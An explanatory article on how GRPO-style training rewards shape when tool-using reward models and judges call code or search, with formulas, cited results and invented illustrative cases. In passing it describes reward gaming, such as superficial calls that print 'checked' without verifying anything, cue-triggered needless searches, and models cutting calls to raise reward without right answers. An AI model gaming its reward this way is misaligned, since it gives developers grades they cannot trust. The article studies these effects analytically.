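# How training rewards shape when reward models call tools

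## Reward models that call tools, and how they can call them badly

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores the outputs of another model. Developers use reinforcement learning to train large language models to write the kinds of responses that a reward model scores highly. They also use reward models to pick the best of several drafts and to grade finished systems. Some newer reward models can run code or query a search engine before they give a score, and developers use reinforcement learning to teach them when to do so. Depending on how this training rewards them, they can learn to check the claims that need checking or to run searches that don't affect the scores they give.

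The ordinary kind of reward model outputs a single number. People read two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one, and the model learns to score the better one higher. Li, Chai and colleagues (2023), in *Tool-Augmented Reward Modeling*, give the usual loss, the quantity that training pushes down:

loss = −log σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b))

Here x is the prompt, a the preferred answer, b the other answer and r the model's score. The function σ maps any number to between 0 and 1. The loss shrinks as the preferred answer's score rises relative to the other's. This kind of model scores answers using only what is stored in its weights, so it cannot look up yesterday's weather and is unreliable at long arithmetic.

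A generative reward model, or judge, is a language model that writes out its reasoning before it scores a response, chooses between two, or picks the best from a longer list. Written reasoning helps with many judgments, but it does not make a language model good at counting. *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a poem written for a user who wanted at least 350 words about eucalyptus trees. A judge that works only in text miscounts the poem as 392 words and passes it. A judge with a Python interpreter runs a two-line program that splits the poem at the spaces and counts the pieces. The count is 321, so the judge fails the poem.

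### How a judgment with tools runs

TIR-Judge, built by Xu and colleagues, writes some reasoning and then a block of code. Text generation stops while an outside interpreter runs the code, and the output goes into the judge's context, the text it can read. The judge then reasons further and either writes more code or gives its verdict. Each request to the interpreter is a tool call, and one complete attempt at a judgment, with all its reasoning, calls and verdict, is a rollout.

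The TIR-Judge preprint (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) includes a longer case. The prompt asked for a letter written entirely in capitals, with the letter O appearing at least 40 times. Qwen3-8B, an open model judging in text alone, counted 23 in response A and 20 in response B, then wrote that B had more and chose B. The trained judge ran code that counted 58 in A and 60 in B, and also found that B was not entirely in capitals. Since both responses had enough Os, the capitals check decided the verdict. The text-only judge had passed both responses on that check.

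### From demonstrations to reinforcement learning

The first reward models with tools learned from examples. Li and colleagues built Themis, a reward model with seven tools, including a calculator, a code interpreter, a translator and Google search. Themis writes a thought about whether it needs a tool, makes the call, reads the result, writes a rationale and then produces a score. It learned to do this by imitating 13,604 training examples. To create them, copies of GPT-4 wrote plausible wrong answers, decided which tool to call and with what input, and wrote the rationales, while people ran the tools.

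On the matching test set, a 7-billion-parameter Themis trained on all the tools ranked 93.3% of answer pairs correctly, against 75.6% for the same base model without tools. Accuracy rose from 33.7% to 90.9% on translation questions, but only from 94.2% to 98.1% on arithmetic. On questions for Google search it fell from 72.4% to 64.9%, which Li and colleagues attribute to messy data from overlapping sources. To test whether Themis used what its tools returned, they also changed a weather report from sunny to raining, so that the right answer became the wrong one. Accuracy against the edited facts dropped only slightly, so the scores did depend on the tool's output.

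Imitation has a weakness as a way to teach a reward model when to call a tool. Themis was trained on examples with and without tool calls, but these record when GPT-4 called a tool, not whether the call made Themis more accurate. In 2025, TIR-Judge and *OpenReward*, a judge for long-form tasks, replaced the demonstrations with reinforcement learning on verdicts. The judge tries each judgment in several ways, and training favors the ones that reach correct verdicts.

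The usual algorithm is GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning. TIR-Judge uses a variant with the same core. For each prompt, training goes through these steps:

1. Sample a group of rollouts from the current judge. TIR-Judge uses eight.
2. Give each rollout a reward, for example 1 if the verdict matches the reference label and 0 if it does not.
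3. Turn each reward into an advantage by comparing it with the rest of the group.
4. Adjust the judge's weights so that text from rollouts with a positive advantage becomes more likely, and text from rollouts with a negative advantage less likely.

For rollout i in a group of n, with rewards R₁ to Rₙ, the advantage is

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R₁, …, Rₙ)) / std(R₁, …, Rₙ)

where std is the standard deviation. Suppose six of eight rollouts reach the right verdict. The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right rollout gets an advantage of about +0.58 and each wrong one about −1.73. In this basic form of GRPO every token of a rollout, meaning every word or fragment of a word, receives the same advantage. A line of code that settled the verdict gets +0.58, and so does a line of code that printed something the judge already knew.

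If all eight rollouts earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the judge learns nothing from the prompt, so Xu and colleagues drop prompts on which the judge is always right or always wrong. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to prompts whose answers vary little in correctness. With seven right verdicts out of eight, the one wrong verdict gets an advantage of −2.65. Because of the division, a difference of 0.01 in reward also produces the same advantages as a difference of 1, if nothing else in the group differs. A small bonus or penalty for a tool call can therefore have a larger effect than its size suggests.

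When a judge calls tools, its rollout includes the tools' outputs, which the judge did not write. Training normally masks these tokens, meaning it leaves them out of the loss, though the judge still reads them. *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) did this for a model that answers questions with a search engine, and TIR-Judge follows it. Without the mask, as *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains, training teaches a model to predict the search engine's output as if the model had chosen it. *ZeroSearch* (2025) measured the effect on a small question-answering agent, which averaged 36.1 over seven benchmarks with the mask and 34.5 without it. With the mask, the reward acts on the judge's decision to call a tool, the code or query it writes, and how it interprets the result.

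Themis is a partial exception, because its imitation loss included tool outputs by default, and excluding them lowered accuracy by 2.4 points. This result is not an argument against masking tool outputs in reinforcement learning, because learning to predict a calculator's output from an example differs from reinforcing that output.

### When a call is worth making

Whether a reward teaches good tool use depends on what a good call is. Let p0 be the chance that the judge reaches the right verdict without the call, and p1 the chance with it. Let c be the cost of the call, in units of a right verdict: a cost of 0.05 means that 20 calls are worth as much as one more right verdict. Count a right verdict as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Going without the call is then worth p0 on average, and making it is worth p1 − c. The call pays when p1 − c exceeds p0, or

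p1 − p0 > c

The idea is an old one in decision theory. Liu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *ToolGate*, trace it to Ronald Howard's 1966 work on the value of information. They define the value of a call as the agent's chance of a right final answer with the call minus its chance without it. Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, derive the same rule by comparing scores with and without the tool. They add that the gain can never exceed 1 − p0, where p0 is the model's chance of being right without the tool, because a tool can only fix answers the model would have got wrong. If a judge is already right 98% of the time, no call with a penalty above 0.02 is worth making, however good the tool is.

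A judge can break the rule by making a needless call, where p1 − p0 is smaller than c, or by skipping a check where p1 − p0 is larger than c. Either mistake loses the difference between p1 − p0 and c. A call that lowers accuracy, because the tool returns something wrong or the judge misreads the output, is needless even when c is zero. Superficial calls, such as running a program that only prints the word "checked", satisfy a reward rule but verify nothing.

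Whether a tool call is sensible or needless depends on how likely it was to help, not on whether it did. A sensible call will often confirm the reward model's initial verdict, and a needless one will occasionally correct a wrong verdict by luck.

The cost of a tool call includes money, time and computation. Running a few lines of code on the developer's own machine costs almost nothing. Search costs more, and ZeroSearch puts the price of about 64,000 Google queries at $587, or just under a cent each. If a developer would pay 30 cents for one more correct verdict, c for a search is about 0.03, before counting the delay and the extra text the judge must read.

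The three cases below are invented, and their figures are illustrative. In the first, the judge must decide whether a response meets a word-count constraint, and the tool is a code interpreter. In the second, a response makes an obscure factual claim, and the tool is a search engine whose results help a little. In the third, the judge compares two replies in a friendly chat, where there is nothing to compute or look up.

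| Illustrative case | p0 | p1 | Gain | If c = 0.02 | If c = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-count constraint | 0.60 | 0.96 | 0.36 | Call | Call |
| Obscure factual claim | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.06 | Call | Do not call |
| Chat reply | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.00 | Do not call | Do not call |

The word count and the chat reply are easy to get right in principle. The factual claim is harder because the right decision depends on the penalty for searching, c. A search is worth making if c is below 0.06 and needless if c is above it. A judge that skips the search at c = 0.02 loses only 0.04 per case, which is easy to overlook in an average over many kinds of prompt.

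### What models do without training for it

With real judges, p1 can fall below p0 even where a tool ought to help. In the preprint, Xu and colleagues gave the untrained Qwen3-8B a code interpreter and had it score responses one at a time. Its accuracy fell from 57.4% to 34.0% on instructions that a program can check, such as word counts, but rose from 64.2% to 72.4% on mathematics. Syntax errors appeared in only about 5% of the untrained model's code, which seems too few to explain a drop of that size. After reinforcement learning, a judge built on the same model reached 77.8% on the checkable instructions. The value of a call therefore depends on both the judge and the tool, and a call that is needless for an untrained judge can become worth making once the judge has learned to write the right program.

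Stronger models also call tools badly. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, judged less accurately on some benchmarks when it could execute code. On RewardBench, a general test of judges, its accuracy at choosing between two responses fell from 93.4% to 90.1%. Xu and colleagues attribute the drop to a limit on the number of turns, because the model sometimes made too many calls and never reached a verdict. They also trained judges with and without code execution on identical data. The text-only judges did slightly better on chat and safety prompts, which is consistent with the third invented case.

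Most of the detailed evidence on individual calls comes from agents that answer questions rather than from judges. Wu and colleagues tested seven models on describing people, places and other entities, with web search available. They compared each model's decisions about when to search with the best choices for that model in hindsight, which no real model could fully match. Mistral 3.1 24B never searched and scored 0.70, while the hindsight policy scored 0.88 by searching on 51% of items. Llama 3.2 3B searched every time and also scored 0.70, against 0.83 for searching on 57%. GPT-5.5 searched on 32% of items, close to the hindsight policy's 39%, but scored 0.85 against a possible 0.94 because it searched on the wrong items, which a count of calls would not show.

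Liu and colleagues asked a visual question-answering agent for its best answer just before and just after each of 15,782 calls to tools such as text recognition and object detection. The call corrected a wrong answer in 11.8% of cases and replaced a right answer with a wrong one in 9.9%. The other 78.3% of calls didn't change whether the answer was right. Some of those may have helped later in the rollout, so that figure may overstate how many calls were wasted, but this doesn't easily explain why calls did harm nearly as often as they helped.

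Liu and colleagues also identify a difficulty that any reward for tool use has to overcome. A single rollout records how the judgment came out with the calls the judge made, but not how it would have come out without them. It therefore doesn't show p1 − p0, the quantity that separates a good call from a needless one.

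## Rewarding only a correct verdict

The simplest reward for training a judge is 1 when its verdict matches the reference label and 0 otherwise. This outcome-only reward has no term for tool calls, but it still changes how often the judge makes them, because rollouts with and without a call reach the right verdict at different rates.

### How the reward moves the call rate

Let q be the judge's call rate on one prompt, meaning the share of its rollouts that contain at least one tool call. As before, p1 is the chance of a right verdict with a call and p0 the chance without one. The average reward on the prompt is

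mean reward = q·p1 + (1 − q)·p0

A rollout with a call earns p1 on average, so it beats the mean by (1 − q)(p1 − p0). Rollouts with a call make up a share q of the total. Multiplying the two gives the overall push toward calling:

push = q(1 − q)(p1 − p0)

A positive push raises the call rate and a negative one lowers it. GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, which changes the size of the push but not its direction. In *PRIOR*, Hu, Lee and colleagues (2026) derive the same expression for how fast the call rate changes. They use an idealized model of training in which a rollout becomes more likely in proportion to how far its reward exceeds the average. They note that this model is not exactly GRPO.

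The formula assumes that the tool call causes the difference between p1 and p0. If a judge calls tools mostly in rollouts where it is already likely to be wrong, those rollouts will reach a correct verdict less often for that reason, and training may discourage calls that helped.

Here is the push for the three invented cases, at a call rate of one half and at a call rate of 1%:

| Illustrative case | p1 − p0 | Push at q = 0.50 | Push at q = 0.01 |
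|---|---|---|---|
| Word-count constraint | 0.36 | 0.0900 | 0.0036 |
| Obscure factual claim | 0.06 | 0.0150 | 0.0006 |
| Chat reply | 0.00 | 0 | 0 |

Training pushes the judge toward counting words with code six times as strongly as toward searching for the obscure claim. Because the formula leaves out the cost of a call, c, training still favors the search at c = 0.10, where it is needless. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (Zeng, You and colleagues, 2026) argues that, for agents that solve math problems, a gain of 0.0001 is enough to make calling the best policy when calls have no cost. In real training, noise would hide a gain that small, but it might not hide a gain of a few points.

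On the chat reply, the reward pushes the judge neither toward nor away from calling the tool, however often it already calls it. The same weights produce the judge's behavior on all prompts, so its behavior here depends on what it learned from other prompts. If training on word counts makes it more likely to write code in general, it may also write code when judging friendly chat, and it loses no reward by doing so.

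### How useful checks go unlearned

At a call rate of 1%, the push is about a twenty-fifth of what it is at 50%. Sampling makes this worse, because with eight rollouts per prompt, 92% of groups contain no call, and GRPO cannot compare calling the tool with not calling it. A judge can therefore keep skipping a very useful check simply because it almost never tries it.

A judge that writes bad code gets a clear signal, but one that discourages tool calls. Its accuracy with calls, p1, is below its accuracy without them, p0, so training lowers the call rate. Xu and colleagues found such a gap on checkable instructions when they gave an untrained Qwen3 judge a code interpreter. Training also favors the rollouts whose code worked, which raises p1, and calls survive if p1 overtakes p0 before they die out. In the idealized model this can't happen, because p1 grows at the rate p1(1 − p1) and p0 at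 the rate p0(1 − p0), so whichever starts lower stays lower. But that model treats each prompt in isolation. A real judge can learn to write a word counter on one prompt and use it on the next, so its p1 may overtake p0 in time.

The form of the verdict also matters, because a judge that guesses between two responses is right half the time. Suppose that four of eight rollouts count the words with code and reach the right verdict, while the other four guess and two of them are right. The two lucky guesses get the same advantage as the four checked verdicts. Calling the tool still gets a higher advantage on average, because both wrong verdicts were guesses. But if only two of the eight rollouts had guessed, there would be a one-in-four chance that both were right. All eight would then get the same reward, and the judge would learn nothing from the group.

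Guessing also limits how much a judge can gain by checking. If p0 is at least 0.5, then p1 − p0 is at most 0.5. An agent that must produce a number has almost no chance of guessing it, so its gain can come close to 1. Results from agents that solve math problems may therefore overstate how strongly an outcome-only reward would push a judge to check.

### A verifier trained only on its verdicts

In *AgentV-RL*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a verifier with a reward of this kind. It reads a math problem and a proposed solution, plans a series of checks, carries them out one by one, and ends with "true" or "false". It can run Python during the checks, at most three times per rollout. The verifier works in two roles. As a forward checker, it follows the solution from the premises to the answer, and as a backward checker, it starts at the answer and works out what must hold for it to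 be right.

The verifier, built on the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B, first imitated about 15,000 synthetic examples of such checking, all of which ended in the right verdict. Zhang and colleagues then ran GRPO on another 50,000 samples, with a reward of +1 for a right verdict and −1 for a wrong one. Using −1 instead of 0 does not change the advantages, because GRPO rescales the rewards within each group. The reward has no term for making a call, avoiding one or writing code that runs. The three-call limit prevents further calls but does not reduce the reward. Because the verifier had already imitated examples with tool calls, it did not have to learn to use Python starting from a call rate near zero.

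To test it, Zhang and colleagues had another model write up to 128 solutions to each problem and let the verifier pick the one it was most confident in. With 128 candidates, the picks were right on this share of problems:

| Model choosing the solution | MATH500 | Gaokao2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before this training | 72.4% | 51.9% |
| Verifier without Python | 77.4% | 55.1% |
| Verifier with Python | 79.0% | 57.4% |

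On both benchmarks, the step-by-step checking procedure added more than Python did. With 32 or 64 candidates, Python added between 0.2 and 2.6 points. On MATH500, 0.2 points is one problem out of 500. These figures measure how often the chosen solution is right rather than how often a verdict is right, so they do not give p1 − p0 directly. But they suggest that the average gain from a tool is modest for a verifier that already reasons carefully in text.

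The call statistics suggest that some wrong verdicts may have come from skipped checks. The verifier made 1.60 calls on average when its verdict was right and 1.34 when it was wrong. The medians were one and zero, so at least half of the wrong verdicts came without any call. Faulty code does not explain the difference, because the share of calls that ran successfully was similar for right and wrong verdicts (88.2% and 87.3%). Zhang and colleagues conclude that correct verification tends to benefit from somewhat more tool use. That may be so, but solutions full of arithmetic are well suited to Python and may also be easier to judge, while Python has little to compute when the flaw is a gap in a proof. Testing whether the missing calls would have helped would require forcing the verifier to make them. The statistics also describe the verifier only after training, so they do not show whether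 the reward raised or lowered its call rate.

### Calls that follow a cue

In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied how a habit learned on one kind of question spreads to another. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as an answering agent, not a judge, on 500 factual questions, where web search helps, and 500 math problems, where Python can help. The reward was 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise.

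In each training run they added one irrelevant cue to all the factual questions and to none of the math problems. One cue was a made-up label, "Source: [WEB_INDEX_742]". Another was the tag "[REFERENCE]", and the third was an instruction to put the final answer between answer tags. They then gave the trained agent math problems with and without the cue. Web search is no use on these, so any rise in searching comes from the cue. The search rates were:

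| Cue | DeepMath, with / without cue | GSM8K, with / without cue |
|---|---|---|
| Web-index label | 22.6% / 2.7% | 40.1% / 0.9% |
| Answer-tag instruction | 23.4% / 1.7% | 9.5% / 0.0% |
| Reference tag | 9.5% / 1.8% | 21.3% / 1.2% |

DeepMath contains difficult problems, and GSM8K contains grade-school arithmetic. The largest rise was 39.2 points. Adding the cue at test time raised searching by at most 1.8 points for agents trained on the same questions without cues.

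The cues lowered accuracy by very different amounts. With the web-index label on GSM8K, the agent searched at a rate of 40%, but its accuracy fell only from 84.4% to 83.0%. With the answer-tag instruction, its accuracy fell from 93.4% to 81.6%, although it searched much less. That instruction also changes how the agent must write its answer, so searching may not be the only cause of the drop. An outcome-only reward would hardly discourage searches that lower accuracy as little as those under the web-index label. In this training, it could not discourage cued searches on math problems because the cue never appeared on one.

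Yang and colleagues also varied how closely the answer-tag cue tracked the factual questions. When 80% of the training examples with the cue were factual, the cue still raised searching on DeepMath by 11.7 points, but at 70% the effect disappeared. They ran each condition only once, for 30 training steps, so the exact threshold may not hold elsewhere.

The same method failed with code. Yang and colleagues put cues such as a notebook-cell header or the tag "[CODE]" on the math problems and looked for needless Python calls on factual questions. These calls rose by at most 5.2 points, close to the 4.1 points in the matching run without cues. They argue that an agent associates a cue with a tool only once it has learned to use the tool well. During training, accuracy on factual questions climbed from about 45% to 75%, while accuracy on math stayed between 45% and 50%. This fits the formula, since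 training does not reinforce calls to a tool that does not raise accuracy, and so the agent does not learn to make those calls in response to a cue.

The code cues might also have simply been weaker, so the researchers swapped the two kinds of cue. When they put code cues on the factual questions, where the agent did learn to search, searching on math rose by at most 3.5 points. When they put search cues on the math problems, Python calls on factual questions rose by at most 2.2 points. A strong shortcut therefore seems to need both a tool the agent has learned to use and a cue whose meaning suits that tool. The evidence for the first condition is thinner, because search was the well-learned tool in every run. The researchers didn't test code cues on an agent that had learned to use Python well.

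A judge could learn similar shortcuts if, for example, all its fact-checking prompts came from one dataset with its own template. It might then search whenever a prompt used that template and skip the search when a doubtful claim appeared in another format.

Yang and colleagues' remedy is to penalize needless calls directly. A small language model, GPT-5 Nano, reads the question, the name of the tool and the input to the tool, and labels the call necessary or unnecessary. The reward becomes

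reward = (1 if the answer is right, otherwise 0) − 0.5 × (number of unnecessary calls)

With this penalty, searching on math problems fell to 0.3% or less, with or without a cue. Accuracy on GSM8K with the web-index label rose from 83.0% to 92.8%.

This would be a risky reward for a judge. GPT-5 Nano's instructions define a call as necessary only if a competent model could not answer correctly without it, and they list double-checking as unnecessary. Double-checking is much of what a judge uses tools for. If u is the chance that a call is labeled "unnecessary", the call raises the expected reward only when p1 − p0 exceeds 0.5u. In the word-count case, where the gain is 0.36, the judge would learn to stop counting with code once u passed 0.72. If a judge choosing between two options does at least as well as guessing without the call, the gain cannot exceed 0.5, so a call that is always labeled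 unnecessary can never raise the expected reward. Yang and colleagues report the penalty's effects only on math problems, where every search is needless, so their results cannot show whether it also makes a judge skip checks.

### Why some studies find too few calls and others too many

Outcome-only training has reduced tool use in one study and increased it in others. The outcome-only variant of the judge in *OpenReward* stopped searching. Among agents that answer questions themselves, Zeng and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter math agent went from 2.2 rounds of tool calls per problem to 6.8. The increase was smaller in *Learning to Use Tools* (2026), where an agent that solves number puzzles went from just under one call per attempt to about one, while its accuracy improved.

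The formula offers an explanation, though none of these studies was designed to test it. Training should increase calls when the model rarely succeeds without the tool and already uses it competently, so that p0 is low and p1 is well above it. It should reduce calls when the model uses the tool badly or can do nearly as well by guessing. If the model rarely calls the tool to begin with, the call rate should change little.

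Zeng and colleagues' own results fit this reading. They trained a 32-billion-parameter agent with an outcome-only reward. On problems from the AIME 2025 competition, where its accuracy started at 15%, it went from 1.4 to 4.1 rounds of tool calls. On GSM8K, where its accuracy started at 91%, it went from 1.0 to 0.5. The reward was the same in both cases, but tool use could raise accuracy far more on the competition problems.

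The formula covers only whether an agent calls a tool, so it does not by itself explain why an agent would make seven calls instead of two. Part of the reason may be that GRPO credits every call in a successful rollout equally, including those that add nothing. Zeng and colleagues estimated the most calls their agents could reasonably need, using correct answers from 1,024 attempts per problem before reinforcement learning. After training, the agents consistently exceeded that number.

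Hu and colleagues come closest to a test. They prepared three versions of one visual question-answering agent by having it imitate examples with different numbers of tool calls, and then gave all three the same outcome-only training. The tools were Python and a function that enlarges part of an image. The second column shows how much accuracy changed when the agent had access to tools, before reinforcement learning:

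| Calls in the tool-using examples | Change in accuracy with tools | Questions with a call, before training | Questions with a call, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.3 points | 67.7% | 75.0% |
| 2 or 3 | −14.7 points | 58.5% | 20.8% |
| 4 or more | −20.1 points | 50.6% | 5.4% |

The two agents that tools had made much less accurate mostly stopped calling them. All three agents started with high call rates, so a lack of attempts cannot explain this. The first agent is harder to explain, because its call rate rose although tools had not improved its accuracy overall. Tools may still have helped it on some questions. It ended up calling tools on three quarters of questions, and access to them then raised its accuracy by 0.02 points. When tools barely affect accuracy, an outcome-only reward gives the agent little incentive to change how often it calls them, so unnecessary calls continue.

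Hu and colleagues trace the difference to how much the agents reasoned before each call. The one-call examples averaged 623 tokens of reasoning before a call, and those with four or more calls averaged 161. When the researchers kept only the many-call examples with the longest reasoning before each call, the resulting agent gained 1.2 points from tools after reinforcement learning, whereas the original had lost 2.7. However, the new agent did not call tools more often on every benchmark. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) reports a related pattern in agents that zoom in on images. Outcome-only training reduced the harm from tool calls more reliably than it taught the agents to use the calls to correct their mistakes.

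Early training can also have a lasting effect on how often an agent calls tools. In *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent rewarded only for accuracy stayed near one call per question. Another agent, which was first rewarded for using tools, made three to five calls per question throughout a second stage without a tool bonus.

Successful calls can also drop for reasons unrelated to whether calling a tool increases reward. *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It* (2026) describes small models whose reward crashed during training because they had begun to mix up the special markers that separate a tool call from ordinary text, although they kept much of their skill with tools. A developer has to read the rollouts as well as count the calls to distinguish this failure from a learned preference for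 skipping checks.

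## Charging for every call

An outcome-only reward ignores the resources a tool call uses, so it encourages any call that raises accuracy, however slightly. The most direct remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward for each call. This penalty applies to useful checks as well as needless ones, and a judge will skip a useful check if the penalty exceeds the gain. Some newer rewards vary the penalty with how much the model needs the tool, but the ones below penalize every call, or every call beyond a minimum.

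### Three ways to charge

The simplest form subtracts a fixed amount per call. Let n be the number of calls in a rollout and c the charge for each, which may differ from the real cost. Correctness here is the outcome-only reward of 1 or 0:

reward = correctness − c·n

Calling the tool increases the expected reward when p1 − p0 > c. This matches the earlier rule for a worthwhile call if the developer sets c to the real cost of the call.

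A multiplicative discount takes away a share of the reward for a right verdict. If d is the share the judge keeps after calling a tool, then

reward = correctness × d with any call, and correctness × 1 with none

Here calling a tool gives a higher expected reward when d·p1 > p0. *MMSearch-R1* (Wu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) used this form of reward for an agent that answers questions about images.

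The third form compares a rollout with the correct rollout that made the fewest calls on the same prompt. If every correct rollout made at least one call, only calls after the first lower the reward. *Acting Less is Reasoning More! Teaching Model to Act Efficiently* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2025) bases its method, OTC-PO, on this idea.

For each of the three invented cases, the table shows the average reward with one call minus the average reward without it. A negative number means that skipping the call earns more reward on average.

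| Illustrative case | c = 0.02 | c = 0.10 | c = 0.40 | d = 0.9 | d = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-count constraint | +0.34 | +0.26 | −0.04 | +0.26 | −0.02 |
| Obscure factual claim | +0.04 | −0.04 | −0.34 | −0.02 | −0.24 |
| Chat reply | −0.02 | −0.10 | −0.40 | −0.08 | −0.30 |

Suppose each call uses resources worth 0.02. The search for the obscure claim is then worth making because it gains 0.06, but the judge skips it under a charge of 0.10 or a discount to 0.9. At c = 0.40 or d = 0.6, the judge also stops using a tool to count words. With d = 0.6, it loses 36 points of accuracy to gain about 0.02 of reward.

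The same discount affects a judge more than an agent that answers open questions, because a judge is more likely to guess correctly and so has a higher p0. A call raises the expected reward only if d is greater than p0/p1. When p0 is near zero, almost any d meets this condition. If a judge is right 90% of the time without the tool and d is 0.9, no call raises its expected reward, even one that guarantees the right verdict.

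### What GRPO does to a small charge

These comparisons use average rewards, but GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which can magnify a small charge. For example, if four correct rollouts make 0, 0, 1 and 1 calls, a fixed charge c gives them rewards of 1, 1, 1 − c and 1 − c. The mean is 1 − c/2 and the standard deviation is c/2, so c cancels and the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1 whether c is 0.01 or 0.5.

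In a group with two right and two wrong verdicts, c no longer cancels. If one rollout of each kind made a call, the advantages are:

| Rollout | c = 0.01 | c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Right, no call | +1.01 | +1.34 |
| Right, one call | +0.99 | +0.45 |
| Wrong, no call | −0.99 | −0.45 |
| Wrong, one call | −1.01 | −1.34 |

At c = 0.01, a call lowers the advantage by 0.02, compared with 2 in the group where all four verdicts were right. A small charge therefore affects training almost entirely through groups whose verdicts all match the label. This is partly desirable, since a judge that is always right on a prompt may not need the tool, but some of those right verdicts may be lucky guesses. In the word-count case, if two rollouts count with code and two do not, all four are right in a third of groups, and in each of those groups training discourages counting with code as strongly as GRPO allows.

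The next table averages over all possible outcomes of such groups, in which two rollouts make one call each and two make none. It shows the average advantage of the rollouts with a call minus that of the rollouts without. In the last column, training discards groups whose rollouts are all right or all wrong, and these groups count as zero in the average.

| Illustrative case | No charge | c = 0.01 | c = 0.01, with discarding |
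|---|---|---|---|
| Word-count constraint | +0.79 | +0.11 | +0.78 |
| Obscure factual claim | +0.13 | −0.46 | +0.12 |
| Chat reply | 0.00 | −0.65 | −0.01 |

A charge of 0.01 is only a sixth of what the search gains, yet GRPO trains the judge to skip the search. Larger groups weaken this effect because their verdicts are less often all correct. If half the rollouts search, the verdicts on the obscure claim are all correct in 28% of groups of four and 8% of groups of eight.

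A fixed charge causes a similar problem in groups where every verdict is wrong. The rollouts' rewards differ only by the number of calls, so training discourages calls on prompts the judge cannot yet handle. A multiplicative discount avoids this because a wrong verdict earns zero with or without a call.

*DAPO* (2025), a training method built on GRPO, discards groups whose answers are all right or all wrong, as TIR-Judge's training does. Prompts that the model always gets right become more common during training, so DAPO keeps sampling until the batch contains only prompts with mixed results. Without the unanimous groups, a small charge affects training roughly in proportion to its size. The judge keeps the worthwhile search, but the pressure against needless calls in chat almost disappears.

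The exact rule for discarding groups also matters. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) restates DAPO's rule as keeping a group whenever the standard deviation of its rewards is above zero. This is equivalent to filtering on accuracy when the reward depends only on whether the verdict is right. But if calls carry a charge, a group of right verdicts with different numbers of calls has a positive standard deviation, so the reward filter keeps it even though an accuracy filter would drop it. *Failure Makes the Agent Stronger* (2025), on training agents to reflect on failed tool calls, instead requires the variance of the rewards to exceed a threshold. In the group of four right rollouts above, the variance is c²/4, which is 0.000025 for c = 0.01 and 0.0625 for c = 0.5, so the size of c can determine whether this filter keeps the group.

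Large charges cause other problems. At c = 0.5, a right verdict after two calls gets a reward of 0, the same as a wrong verdict after none, so a group containing only these two kinds of rollout provides no training signal. *CARE-PO* (2026) warns that efficiency rewards can equalize a group's scores in this way. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) adds that strong penalties early in training may lead a model to avoid tools altogether. For a judge that still writes bad code, an outcome-only reward already discourages calls, and the charge discourages them further.

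### A discount on searched answers

Wu, Deng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads images and text, to answer factual questions about pictures. It could search by image and by text, at most twice per question. A right answer earned less if the model had searched, and a tenth of the total reward was for following the required format.

They report a penalty factor of 0.1, which most likely means a 10% deduction. *ProMMSearchAgent* (2026), which repeated this reward for comparison, multiplies the reward by 0.9. Across five benchmarks, the base model answered 21.9% of questions correctly without search and 51.6% when it had to make both searches every time. With averages like these, searching earns more reward than not searching whenever the multiplier d is above 0.42, and 0.9 is well above that.

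The trained agent reached 54.6% accuracy while using 67.1% of its allowed searches. It used 88.5% of them on MMSearch, whose questions come from recent news, and 42.5% on SimpleVQA, where the base model already knew more of the answers. This suggests that it learned to search selectively. Training also taught it to write better queries and use the results better, so the gain in accuracy does not come only from choosing when to search.

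Wu, Deng and colleagues then removed the discount, and search rose to nearly 100% of the allowance. The same happened when they kept the discount but trained on an unbalanced mix of questions. The balanced set had about 3,400 questions that needed search and 1,600 that did not. A discount can only discourage search on questions the model could have answered correctly without searching, so it has little effect when the training data contains few of them. The comparison covers reward and search rates during training, so it does not show how the discount affected accuracy.

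Their method for finding questions that need no search would not work for a judge that picks between two responses. They sampled eight answers per question from a preliminary model and labeled the question search-free if any answer was right without a search. On open questions, a right answer is good evidence that the model knows the answer. With two options, eight random guesses include a right one 99.6% of the time, so the method would label nearly every prompt search-free.

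*ProMMSearchAgent* calls the agent trained with its copy of the discount "tool-shy" because it searched less on MMSearch and LiveVQA, another benchmark of recent knowledge, than an agent trained with a different reward. The term is relative, since the "tool-shy" agent still searched at a rate of 88.4% on one of them. Lower search rates alone do not show that more searches would have helped.

### Charging relative to the fewest calls

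OTC-PO assumes that each model needs some minimum number of calls to answer each question. It estimates this as k, the fewest calls in any right rollout so far. With n calls in the current rollout and a limit of C calls, it multiplies the correctness reward by a coefficient:

- 1 if k = 0 and n = 0
- cos(πn / (2n + C)) if k = 0 and n > 0
- sin(πn / (n + k)) if k > 0

For the limit of four calls that Wang and colleagues used with search, a right rollout keeps these shares of its reward:

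| Fewest calls, k | No calls | 1 call | 2 calls | 3 calls | 4 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| 1 | – | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| 2 | – | – | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.87 |

Because the coefficient multiplies correctness, a wrong answer gets no reward however few calls the model made. When Wang and colleagues added the two terms instead, the model raised its reward by making fewer calls without getting the answer right. Multiplication leaves some of this incentive in place if the reward also includes a term for correct formatting. A wrong but well-formatted answer then gets the format reward times the coefficient, which is larger for fewer calls when k = 0.

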